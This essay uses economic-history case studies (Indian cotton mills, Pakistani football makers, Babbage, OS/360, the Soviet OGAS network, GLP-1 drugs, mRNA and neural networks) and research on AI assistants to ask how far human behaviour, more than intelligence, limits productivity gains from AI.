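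Clark then considered the usual explanations. Chinese looms produced about a third less per hour than English ones, when they should have produced more if mills were using cheap labour to get more out of expensive machines. Inexperience doesn't explain much either. Mills in the southern United States grew almost as fast as China's and recruited hill farmers who had never worked in a factory, yet these workers tended more than five times as many machines as Chinese workers did. Mills could also hire expertise from abroad, and in 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British.

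His best evidence comes from migrants. More than a quarter of the workers in northern US cotton mills came from Poland, Portugal, Greece or Italy, where mills needed three to six times as many workers per machine as New England did. A textile worker in Greece did about 23% as much as one in England, but Greek immigrants in American manufacturing and mining earned about 83% as much as English immigrants, adjusted for age. The emigration of only the most capable people seems unlikely to explain this, because Brazilian mills also employed many Portuguese migrants, and the workers in those mills were only a third as efficient as New England's.

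This counts against the idea that less skilled workers were the bottleneck, if skill means something people take with them when they move. Clark thought that workers in low-wage countries could have tended more machines but often refused to. One visitor to a Bombay mill in the 1920s watched two spinning frames for three minutes and saw no broken threads, yet the operatives would not tend more frames. They said they were satisfied with their pay, and that tending more would be unfair to the many men who couldn't find work. Weavers in several countries also resisted tending more looms than was normal locally. Indian weavers resisted a second loom, Russian weavers a third, and British weavers an increase from four to six.

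Clark attributes the differences to local culture, mostly by ruling out other explanations, and he concedes that his sources don't reveal what the local influence was. The Bombay operatives' own explanation seems to me at least partly economic. They said that doubling the number of spindles each worker tended would have put half of them out of work in a city full of unemployed men.

### Workers or managers?

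Gupta (2006), in *Unions, Wages and Labour Productivity*, puts more of the blame on low wages and managers. Gupta compared mills across India in five years between 1889 and 1933. Bombay's mills used the fewest workers per machine, even though labour was most militant there. If workers' resistance had caused the overstaffing, it should have been worst in Bombay. Gupta estimates that in 1929, after a decade of strikes, labour in Bombay was 48% more efficient than in regions outside the two main textile cities.

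The merchants who ran Indian mills mostly had little technical training, and they left hiring and discipline to labour recruiters known as jobbers. Gupta attributes Bombay's lead to higher wages, which forced its managers to economise on labour, whereas managers elsewhere could afford to waste it. But Bombay was already ahead in 1910, before most of the strikes, so unions can't be the whole reason.

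The two sides even disagree about how often the thread broke. Gupta cites an estimate that an Indian spinner dealt with nine times as many breaks per 100 spindles as an American, because mills spun finer yarn than their cheap cotton was suited to. If so, the extra workers had plenty to do, and the fault lay with whoever chose the cotton. Clark replies that mills also overstaffed jobs that cotton quality couldn't affect, such as removing full spools. In *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills*, Gupta also suggests that poorly fed workers may have been unable to work harder. Indian factory workers weighed only 105 pounds on average, but few mill jobs required strength.

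Nagar (2026), in *Why Was India Able to Beat Britain At Jute But Not Cotton*, supports Clark with evidence from jute, a coarse fibre. Indian cotton mills used about 3.9 times as many workers per spindle as British mills and 2.7 times as many per loom. In jute, where India beat Britain, the ratio was only 1.6. Nagar calculates that before 1920, British staffing levels would have raised an Indian spinning mill's profits by at least 40–50% and doubled those of a weaving mill. Since owners could easily hire British managers, Nagar doubts that they would have passed up these profits for 70 years if better management alone could have achieved those staffing levels.

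In *Why Nations Fail*, Wolcott and Clark (1999) likewise found that Bombay's managers performed well on everything measurable. Some Bombay mills tried to cut staffing, but according to Nagar, the workers demanded enough extra pay to cancel the savings.

Nagar's argument depends on the assumption that firms don't overlook large profits for decades. A trial among weaving firms near the same city, now called Mumbai, tested a very similar assumption.

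### Free consultants for Indian weavers

The economist Nicholas Bloom and several colleagues ran the trial from 2008 to 2010 and followed up in 2017. They reported the results in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) and *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018). The sample was small, with 28 plants in 17 firms, but the firms were family businesses with about 270 employees each and an average of 20 years in operation.

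Consultants spent a month in every plant in the experiment and recommended improvements. They then spent four months helping a randomly chosen group of plants carry out the recommendations. The 38 practices, in areas such as quality control, yarn stocks and maintenance, were ordinary in American, European and Japanese factories. Before the trial, 93% of the plants chosen for the extra help recorded defects in their cloth, but none had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them.

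Plants that got the extra help increased the share of practices they used by 38 percentage points within about a year, compared with 12 points for plants that got only the recommendations. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Bloom and colleagues estimate that profits rose by about $325,000 a year per plant, doubling on average.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that firms had not adopted these profitable practices mainly because they lacked information. Many had not heard of the practices or did not realise what they could achieve. Many directors were sceptical at first, so the consultants often began with easy changes in one part of a factory and extended them once they worked. In a policy brief also titled *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom (2011) added that a 50% tariff on Chinese imports protected badly managed firms. Well-managed firms had trouble growing because the courts were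 too overloaded to deal with fraud and owners were afraid to give much power to managers from outside the family.

These results weaken Nagar's argument, because they show that firms can go years overlooking a chance to double their profits. They don't refute it, since poor management survives more easily where customers can't buy from a better firm, and colonial mills faced much freer competition until India turned to tariffs around 1920.

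By 2017 the plants had lost some of the improvement. Those that received the full help had risen from using 25% of the practices to 60%, then fallen to 46%. The comparison plants had risen from 28% to 40%, then fallen to 32%. Even so, the effect lasted much longer than the three years one leading consultancy expected such changes to last. Bloom and colleagues estimate that output per worker was still 35% higher in the firms that got the full help, though they had to infer this from basic figures such as the number of looms. Plants were more likely to drop a practice when their manager changed or the directors were busy.

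Firms copied the practices to their other plants, but the practices hardly spread between firms. More than 100 plants around Mumbai that took no part in the project did not improve on average between 2008 and 2011, so useful knowledge can stay inside one family's business for years without reaching nearby competitors.

The comparison plants received good advice but adopted less than a third as many new practices as the plants where consultants worked for another four months. This matters for AI because an AI system can now write recommendations for almost nothing. To match the full result, it would also need to do what the consultants did in those four months, or take over the monitoring itself.

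### Football makers who didn't want a better tool

An owner may also lack information because the employees who have it don't want to share it. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) studied football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where 135 firms produce 30 million balls a year. Most balls consist of 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers invented a metal cutting die that gets more pentagons out of each sheet. It lowers total costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

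In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave another 18 firms its value in cash, $300, and gave 79 nothing. They expected the 35 to start using it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. But one large firm that had received nothing bought 40 of the dies.

This firm paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus, while more than 90% of firms paid only by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they learned to use it. A cutter on piece rates therefore lost income, while the owner kept the savings on leather. Some cutters misled the owners about how useful the die was.

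The researchers tested this explanation in September 2013. In each of 15 firms, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the new technology competently. Another 16 firms got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms offered bonuses had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had.

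The numbers are tiny, but the difference holds up in statistical tests designed for small samples. The typical firm would have recovered the $270 in bonuses in about three weeks. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the research, reports no clear relationship between adoption and the ability of either employees or managers.

So the cutters were able to use the die but had good reason not to want it, and more training would not have changed that. The owners could have changed how they paid workers, but either they didn't think of it or they thought it wasn't worth the trouble. This failure of management is why the workers' unwillingness mattered as much as it did. But pay can't be the full explanation, since eight of the 13 firms where bonuses were offered still hadn't adopted the die after six months.

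Atkin and colleagues suggest that similar conflicts could explain some of the missing information in Bloom's firms. AI might help by letting an owner estimate the savings without relying on the cutters. It would help less when the new tool is the AI itself, because a consultant who bills by the hour has the same reason as a piece-rate cutter to tell the boss it doesn't work well.

### Test scores and national income

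The factory studies suggest that individual ability matters less than people tend to assume, and data on test scores partly support this. Garett Jones and Joel Schneider found in 2010 that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average IQ goes with roughly 6% higher income per person. At those rates, a 15-point difference goes with 16% higher wages for an individual and 2.4 times the income per person for a country.

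Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found a similar pattern in school test scores from 50 countries. Between 1960 and 2000, the economies of countries that scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics and science grew about two percentage points faster each year. Over 40 years, that makes a country 2.2 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Individual workers in rich countries earn only about 18% more if their numeracy is one standard deviation higher.

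Garett Jones's explanation is that people benefit from the skill of those around them. He argues that higher-scoring groups save more, cooperate better and vote for better policies. He also uses the O-ring model to argue that less skilled people in a rich country can still earn decent wages in simpler jobs, so pay varies much less within countries than between them.

The national figures probably exaggerate the effect of skill, though. Rich countries can afford better schools and nutrition, and good government may raise both scores and incomes. IQ data for many poor countries also come from small or unrepresentative samples. As Clark's Greek migrants show, people's output can change a great deal when they move to another country, long before the new surroundings could have changed their abilities much.

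Cowen infers from the modest link between IQ and wages that adding intelligence won't raise productivity dramatically. But that link measures what happens when one person is cleverer and everyone else stays the same. It also leaves out most of the benefit that an inventor's work brings to other people. If Garett Jones is right about spillovers, adding intelligence throughout an economy could be worth several times what the wage data suggest.

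Whether AI would bring those spillovers depends on where they come from. An AI that catches its colleagues' mistakes could make a whole team more productive, as a skilled worker does. But if the spillovers come from voters choosing sensible policies, running more copies of a model wouldn't produce them unless the models changed how people vote. I think neither set of numbers is a good estimate of the value of AI, since both measure differences among humans.

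### Does AI help weaker workers catch up?

AI could also reduce the competence problem by making less skilled people better at their jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

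In the 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%. They think the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, and they found signs that agents learned from it. In an O-ring process, help that mostly benefits the weakest workers is especially valuable.

The results were different for small businesses in Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based business adviser on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well did 15–20% better, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did 8–10% worse. An early analysis of the conversations suggested that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder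 problems.

The difference between the two jobs probably explains much of the difference in results. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question and quickly finds out whether it solved the customer's problem. An entrepreneur has to decide which problem to ask about, judge whether the advice suits the business, and then spend money on it. AI seems to reduce the skill gap when it supplies most of the answer, and may widen it when users have to rely on their own judgement.

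AI can also make up for expertise that competent people lack. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI did about as well on product-development tasks as two-person teams without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals.

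Cowen expects AI to make people "somewhat better", and not very quickly. The 34% gain for novices is roughly consistent with that, although it came from an early AI assistant. It is also much smaller than the fourfold difference between English and Indian cotton mills. The Kenyan entrepreneurs used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models, so a newer model might give them better advice or do more of the work itself. It would still need a way to help people who choose the wrong problem to work on.

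## Which research projects stalled because of people?

The cotton mills and football makers already had technology that worked. People can also hold back a technology before it exists, by quarrelling over the research, refusing to fund it or giving up too soon. If this happens often, AI that produces more ideas may not help much, because the same people will still decide which ideas to pursue.

Six well-known projects make a reasonable test. For each, we can ask whether anyone had the idea, whether the tools of the time were good enough, what delayed the work, what ended the delay, and whether more intelligence would have helped.

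### Babbage and his engineer

In 1821 the mathematician Charles Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were checking astronomical tables and kept finding errors. Babbage exclaimed that he wished steam had done the calculations. Navigators, engineers and insurers all relied on printed tables, so he designed a machine, the Difference Engine, to calculate the tables and mould the printing plates.

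The machine only needed to add. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2. With the right starting numbers, a machine can therefore produce every later square by repeated addition, and the same method works for any polynomial.

The government paid for Babbage's calculating machine, and a master toolmaker, Joseph Clement, made the parts. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, the design called for 25,000 parts, and in 1832 Clement delivered a working piece, one-seventh of the calculating section. The next year he stopped work and dismissed his men after a dispute with Babbage over compensation for moving his workshop closer to Babbage's house. Nobody finished the machine. The Treasury had spent about £17,500, the price of 22 new steam locomotives, and about 12,000 unused parts went for scrap.

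Doron Swade, a curator at London's Science Museum, found no evidence from the time for the claim, once common in histories of computing, that Victorian engineering was too imprecise for Babbage's engines. Swade (1999) reports in *Babbage Difference Engine #2* that machine tools of the period could repeat a part to within about one and a half thousandths of an inch.

His museum then built an engine to find out. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, the builders used modern manufacturing methods but took care never to exceed the precision Babbage could have achieved. The calculating section was working by 1991 and the printer by 2002.

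This settles the question of precision but not of cost. The museum built Difference Engine No. 2, a later design that Babbage never tried to make and that had only 8,000 parts, whereas Clement had to produce 25,000 parts with the methods of the 1820s. The modern builders also fell behind schedule. Swade (2000), in *The building of a time machine*, recalls that a small test piece took four years instead of one, that the original drawings contained errors, and that IBM insisted on being the only sponsor and then pulled out. Since even a museum with a finished design ran this late, Babbage's personality can't explain all of his delays.

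Babbage's personality didn't help. In 1830 he published a savage attack on the Royal Society, whose leading members had supported his requests for government money. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal and an adviser to the government, thought the engine worthless. The government had set no budget or delivery date. Babbage had inherited about £100,000 and could have paid to finish the engine himself, which might have cost another £16,000.

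In *Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1*, Roberts suggests that slow payment was possibly the main cause of the quarrel with Clement. He shows that Clement provided most of the project's working capital and waited to be repaid. Clement submitted his bills about every six months, and eminent engineers checked them without pay when they had time. Treasury auditors then questioned the bills in detail, often adding a month or more. In January 1834 Clement asked to resume work, provided that the accounts became quarterly and the people checking them were paid.

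The idea and most of the means to carry it out existed, but bad management stopped the work. Competent administration might have helped more than a cleverer inventor.

It is less clear that the world lost much when Babbage failed to finish his difference engine. Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, read about Babbage's design and built a difference engine with his teenage son Edvard. They completed a prototype in 1843 and two full machines in the 1850s. The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes argued that these engines worked as their designers intended but still failed. Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, points out that a difference engine could only fill in values between ones already calculated, and that skilled table-makers could find most errors by taking differences on paper.

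One of the Scheutzes' engines went to an observatory in Albany, New York. According to the Dudley Observatory's *No Longer in the Collection*, it was useful only when somebody on the staff was skilled enough to repair it. The other calculated a volume of life tables in London but saved little money, and both Scheutzes died bankrupt.

Wilkes concludes that the government was right to stop paying in 1842. He thinks Babbage's later Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer, would have been immensely valuable. But Babbage never asked the government to fund it, and Wilkes doubts that he had worked out the design well enough to write a convincing proposal. People stopped the Difference Engine, but that delayed a machine of limited use. The quarrel can't explain why computers took another century to arrive.

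### Why more programmers made IBM's software later

Unlike Babbage, IBM had plenty of money and workers when it wrote OS/360, the operating system for its new family of computers, in the 1960s. Fred Brooks, who managed the project, recalled that more than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak. The software still came out late, and Brooks thought he had made the delay worse by hiring more people.

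Brooks drew on this experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to formulate what programmers call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He attributed the added delay to training and communication.

New people have to learn the project from those who already know it. Suppose five programmers have one month of work left, and their manager brings in five more. For the first month the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. At the end of the month half of the work remains, and the ten people need another quarter of a month to finish it. The project ends a week later than it would have without the extra help.

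With six months of work left, the same hiring would have cut the remaining time to less than four months. In this example, hiring saves time only if at least six weeks of work remain. The law therefore applies especially when a project is late, which is also when managers tend to hire in a panic.

The cost of communication lasts longer. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, each person has n − 1 colleagues to talk to. Multiplying the two counts each pair twice, so the number of links is

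n(n − 1)/2

Doubling a team from 10 people to 20 raises the number of links from 45 to 190, which can use up the benefit of the extra workers. If each link takes 2% of both people's working time, a team of n people does as much useful work as n × [1 − 0.02(n − 1)] full-time programmers.

| Programmers | Links | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 300 | 13.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 8.8 |
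| 50 | 1,225 | 1.0 |

Beyond about 25 people, this team gets less done with every new member. The 2% is an invented figure. Real organisations avoid the worst of the problem by limiting who has to talk to whom. If 50 people work in ten teams of five, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 145 links instead of 1,225. But someone has to divide the work so that the teams rarely need each other, which is difficult.

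Even well-organised projects can absorb new people only slowly. According to Brooks's notes in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories estimated that a large project can grow by about 30% a year before the strain damages the informal structure people rely on to communicate. At that rate a project takes almost nine years to grow tenfold. But the Jargon File's *Brooks's Law* says the law has limits, citing open-source software, where many volunteers can work on mostly separate pieces.

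Cowen offered little support for his claim that an organisation's output doesn't grow in proportion to its size, but Brooks's law gives it some. The law fits a single project better than a whole economy, however. Patel's ten billion extra workers wouldn't all have to join the same project, and most would never need to speak to each other.

More intelligence would probably have helped OS/360 more than it would have helped Babbage. Brooks favoured small teams built around one outstanding programmer, because a programmer who can do the work of ten removes the need for ten people to coordinate. A capable AI could have the same effect. A large team of AI agents would also need to coordinate, although copies of one model start with the same training and can read a project's documents much faster than a new employee.

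### The Soviet network that ministries would not share

OS/360 was late but it did reach customers. The Soviet Union spent decades discussing a national computer network and never built it.

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, proposed linking the computers of large factories and government agencies to manage the economy. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) reports that he never won the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov promoted a more ambitious version, called OGAS. In the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes it as a real-time network for managing all the information in the command economy.

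The economy badly needed something like this. *Cybernetics Behind the Curtain* quotes the historian Slava Gerovitch, who wrote that a factory manager had to collect more than 60 signatures before making an ordinary flat iron.

Information gave officials power, and a shared network would have moved that power elsewhere. The finance minister, a rival of the statistics agency that stood to gain from OGAS, objected to the plan. In October 1970 the Politburo, the country's highest political body, considered it without the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, or the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, present. According to Danny Reviews' review of Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation*, the meeting "neither fully rejected nor approved" the plan. The next year's party congress endorsed only an expansion of local computer systems, which let organisations computerise without giving up control.

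Peters compares the Soviet network with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969. According to Penguin Random House's *How Not to Network a Nation*, the American network grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research, while self-interested Soviet institutions competed without effective regulation. Gerovitch puts more weight on who was in charge of the reform, writing that the Soviet network's supporters hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

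There are other explanations for the Soviet network's failure. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had only about 5,500 working computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* adds that different Soviet systems were incompatible and that the country had no reliable economic data. Collecting honest data could be dangerous. After the 1937 census found too few people, the authorities suppressed the results and arrested the officials who had gathered them. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the planned network as complex and rigid, almost the opposite of the flexible design that succeeded in America. Furtherfield calls Peters's comparison specious, partly because his book contains little about how the projects ran day to day.

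ARPANET began with four sites, and the Soviet Union had enough computers to start that small and learn, so the shortage of computers doesn't explain why there was no network at all. The bad data are a more serious problem for the project's supporters, but people largely caused that problem too, because managers who would suffer for honest reports had good reason to falsify them.

Of the six cases, OGAS is the clearest example of intelligence failing to help. Its supporters included some of the country's best scientists, and Glushkov was also a skilful political operator. A better algorithm would have made the plan more threatening to any official with something to hide. Even a finished OGAS might not have improved the economy, because faster calculation wouldn't have corrected false figures.

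### Pfizer, Lilly and the injection nobody would want

A company can also abandon a good idea because it misjudges its customers. GLP-1 is a gut hormone that helps the body release insulin after a meal and reduces appetite. Drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), now treat diabetes and obesity.

Jeffrey Flier, who later became dean of Harvard Medical School, worked on GLP-1 with Pfizer's support around 1990. His team had encouraging early results. *Pfizer ended up passing on my GLP-1 work*, by rajlego, quotes Flier's account that executives told the team Pfizer didn't want a new injectable diabetes treatment. They gave the team one year to find a way to deliver the hormone through the nose, skin or mouth. The team couldn't, and Pfizer ended its support.

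Another drug company, Eli Lilly, made a similar decision a few years later. Richard DiMarchi and his colleagues there applied in 1996 for a patent on using this type of drug to treat obesity, and received it in 2003. DiMarchi recalled that Lilly chose to do nothing with it (ConscienHealth, 2025). The company told him that obesity was not a disease, that drugs would never reduce body weight by more than about 5%, and that nobody would take an injection for such a mild condition. In the main trial of semaglutide for obesity, patients lost about 15% of their body weight, and millions of people now inject such drugs every week.

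The executives were therefore wrong about patients, but the drug on offer in 1990 was much worse than the one people inject today. The body destroys natural GLP-1 within minutes. The American Council on Science and Health's *Ripples of Discovery Created a New Wave of Weight-loss Medications* describes how chemists attached a fatty acid to the molecule so that it would bind to a protein in the blood and last longer. The change produced liraglutide, which patients inject once a day. Further changes led to semaglutide, which they inject once a week. Regulators approved liraglutide for obesity in 2014 and semaglutide in 2021.

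Pfizer's decision might have delayed these drugs by several years, but probably not by 30. Attributing all 30 years to Pfizer would assume that the chemistry could have been done at once. Flier guesses that the next important step, identifying the enzyme that destroys GLP-1, would have taken only a few months, but he concedes that "it wasn't a sure thing" and that such work nearly always takes longer than people expect. A similar molecule that researchers isolated in 1990 from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, took 15 years to become a drug.

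The idea of treating obesity with GLP-1 drugs also developed gradually. Daniel Drucker, one of the field's pioneers, told the University of Toronto that nobody in GLP-1 research 25 or 30 years ago set out to invent a weight-loss drug. DiMarchi's patent application suggests that at least a few people had thought of it by 1996, but most of the field was working on diabetes.

More intelligence would have helped here, because much of the delay came from a chemical problem. A system that could design longer-lasting molecules might have made the product attractive before the executives lost patience. In practice, the idea advanced because a competitor pursued it. Lotte Knudsen, a scientist at the Danish company Novo Nordisk, kept working on liraglutide, first for diabetes and then for obesity, so the field did not depend on Pfizer or Lilly changing their minds.

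### Katalin Karikó's rejected grants

For many years, the biochemist Karikó had no rival company to take up her idea of using messenger RNA (mRNA) as a medicine. This molecule carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, so if doctors could deliver the right mRNA, a patient's own cells would make the missing protein or, in a vaccine, a harmless piece of a virus.

Others shared Karikó's idea of using mRNA in medicine. Advanced Science News' *Pioneers in Science* (2021) recounts that she attended a lecture on the subject in Hungary in 1976, only 15 years after scientists had established that the molecule existed. By the 1990s she was at the University of Pennsylvania, where she repeatedly applied for grants and failed to get them. WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher* describes how she also sought venture capital in New York, without success.

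In 1995 the university demoted her, and she later told the news agency AFP that it had assumed she would then leave (Medical Xpress, 2023). It also cut her pay and moved her to a laboratory on the edge of the campus, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *After demoting a scientist and cutting her pay* (2024). An official later told her that she was not of faculty quality, a remark that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) put in its headline when she won the Nobel Prize.

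Salon's *The hero biochemist who pioneered COVID vaccine tech was professionally spurned* (2021) reports that some funders found the idea too novel and others believed the human body would not allow mRNA vaccines to work. The second objection was reasonable for ordinary mRNA, which breaks down easily and can provoke a strong immune reaction. In 2005 Karikó and her colleague Drew Weissman showed that they could avoid much of this reaction by slightly changing the molecule's building blocks.

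Before this discovery, the treatment did not work, so we can't say that the reviewers who rejected it in the early 1990s blocked a finished vaccine. But the discovery came from Karikó, the scientist they had refused to fund. With more money and staff, she might have made it sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023) quotes Weissman as saying that he and Karikó continued afterwards, still with little encouragement from funders or journals. Vaccines also needed tiny fat particles, which other researchers were developing, to carry the mRNA into cells. BioNTech and Moderna took up the technology, and in 2020 the Covid pandemic brought urgent demand, vast sums of money and unusually fast trials.

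The people who rejected Karikó were intelligent and mostly experts, and an AI reviewer trained on the same scientific literature might well have agreed with them. AI would help more by making experiments cheap, because a scientist who can test an unpopular idea without a grant doesn't have to persuade a committee first. Karikó's work needed laboratories, animals and years of salary, so each refusal mattered.

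### Did critics delay neural networks?

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, are another common example of a good idea that experts rejected, but it is easy to overstate how much the rejection delayed progress. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify images by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks. For example, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections can't learn the rule "one or the other but not both".

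In the usual story, told in IISc's *The Perceptron*, this criticism set off the first "AI winter", a long period when funding was scarce. The field revived in the 1980s once researchers added a second layer and could train it. In 2012 the network AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising images by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. On this account, two critics and the funders who listened to them delayed progress by up to 43 years.

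The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed people on both sides and found that the evidence had been more open to interpretation. He argues that the official reading, in which the book proved that researchers had to abandon neural networks, became accepted because it suited symbolic AI, a rival approach in which researchers program explicit rules instead of training a network. Symbolic AI was gaining money and authority at the time. When neural networks returned in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history again.

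So people did influence which approach got support, but the necessary data and computing power were missing too. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled images, which nobody could have collected before the internet. Training it took roughly 500,000 trillion arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, could do at most 36 million a second and would have needed more than 400 years. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that neural networks 20 years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

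A shortage of people may have delayed smaller networks, however. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. The method became popular only in 1986, and by 1989 a network trained with it could read handwritten postcodes. More researchers in the 1970s might have reached that stage some years earlier, though even this network needed a computer that few laboratories could have afforded in 1974.

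The hostility may therefore have delayed useful small networks by up to about ten years. Earlier success could have encouraged companies to build suitable chips sooner, so the hostility may also have delayed the breakthrough of 2012, but by much less. For most of those 43 years, computers were still too slow, and a kinder review of Rosenblatt's work wouldn't have changed that.

### Only some rejected ideas become famous

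Historians write about these projects because they stalled and somebody later showed that the idea had merit. We don't hear much about rejected proposals that were hopeless, and we don't hear about good ideas that nobody revived, so the famous cases could make human error look either more or less common than it is.

A funding agency can judge most proposals correctly and still have a bad policy. Suppose it rejects 1,000 unorthodox proposals that would have cost $1 million each, and five of them would have led to something as valuable as mRNA vaccines. The agency was right to expect failure 99.5% of the time, but rejecting them all was still a terrible mistake, because five such discoveries would have been worth far more than $1 billion. Better judgement about individual proposals would help, but so would a willingness to fund more failures, which depends on what happens to officials who back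 projects that fail.

The length of a delay is also hard to establish, because we have to guess what would have happened otherwise. In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters was asked whether other parts of the Soviet economy had failed for the same reasons as OGAS, and he said he preferred to "leave the extrapolation to others". The same caution applies to attributing all the years between a rejection and a success to the people who said no.

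Several of the ideas survived because somebody else could try them. Novo Nordisk developed what Pfizer and Lilly had given up, and the Scheutzes built what Babbage could not. Karikó's work survived because she refused to stop. If each of ten companies has an 80% chance of rejecting a good idea, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject it is about 11%. In practice, their decisions aren't independent. Pfizer and Lilly both assumed that patients would refuse injections, and Karikó's reviewers shared the same doubts about mRNA. Glushkov had nobody else to ask, because his network needed the consent of a single government.

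## When have people refused technologies that worked, and are they refusing AI?

Italy had four nuclear power plants in 1987 and people who knew how to run them. That year, after the Chernobyl disaster, voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 the country had shut all four plants. They closed because Italians didn't want them, so more skill or better management would not have kept them open.

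A month's pay seems to have persuaded some of the football cutters in Sialkot to stop resisting a new technology, but paying a whole country or profession to do the same is harder.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been looking for cases like Italy's. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes airships and human genetic engineering, which it has not yet investigated. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases in detail in AI Impacts' series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

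### Geoengineering

The first case is a plan to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and could prevent $1–10 trillion a year of climate damage by mid-century. No country has tried it, and in March 2023 nobody was running the outdoor experiments that would help show whether it is safe.

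Scientists long avoided even writing about geoengineering. Only one or two papers a year appeared until 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo by publishing an article on it. By 2009 there were more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists still opposed the idea, and government funders rarely paid for research that the main international climate reports did not recommend. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010. Environmental groups, working with indigenous groups where they could, lobbied advisory committees and governments, and neither experiment went ahead.

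Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) that opponents objected to geoengineering experiments partly because nobody had shown that geoengineering was safe, but nobody could show that without experiments.

Refusing solar geoengineering has not yet lost the world trillions of dollars, because most of the climate damage it would prevent lies decades ahead. The gains would also be spread over the whole world. AI Impacts estimates the net gain to a single large country at around $10 billion a year, which is a much weaker incentive. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies. If so, the benefits would be smaller too. The refusal may also be weakening, since Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency agreed in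 2025 to fund several small outdoor experiments.

### Nuclear power

In the United States, local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts isn't sure whether activists intended this or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built plants.

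After the Fukushima accident of 2011 set off huge protests in Germany, Angela Merkel's government openly decided to close every German nuclear plant. Japan has confirmed one death from radiation in the accident. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of the German plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and that air pollution from the replacement power killed about 1,100 more people a year. The estimated benefit, from avoided waste and accident risk, was about $0.2 billion.

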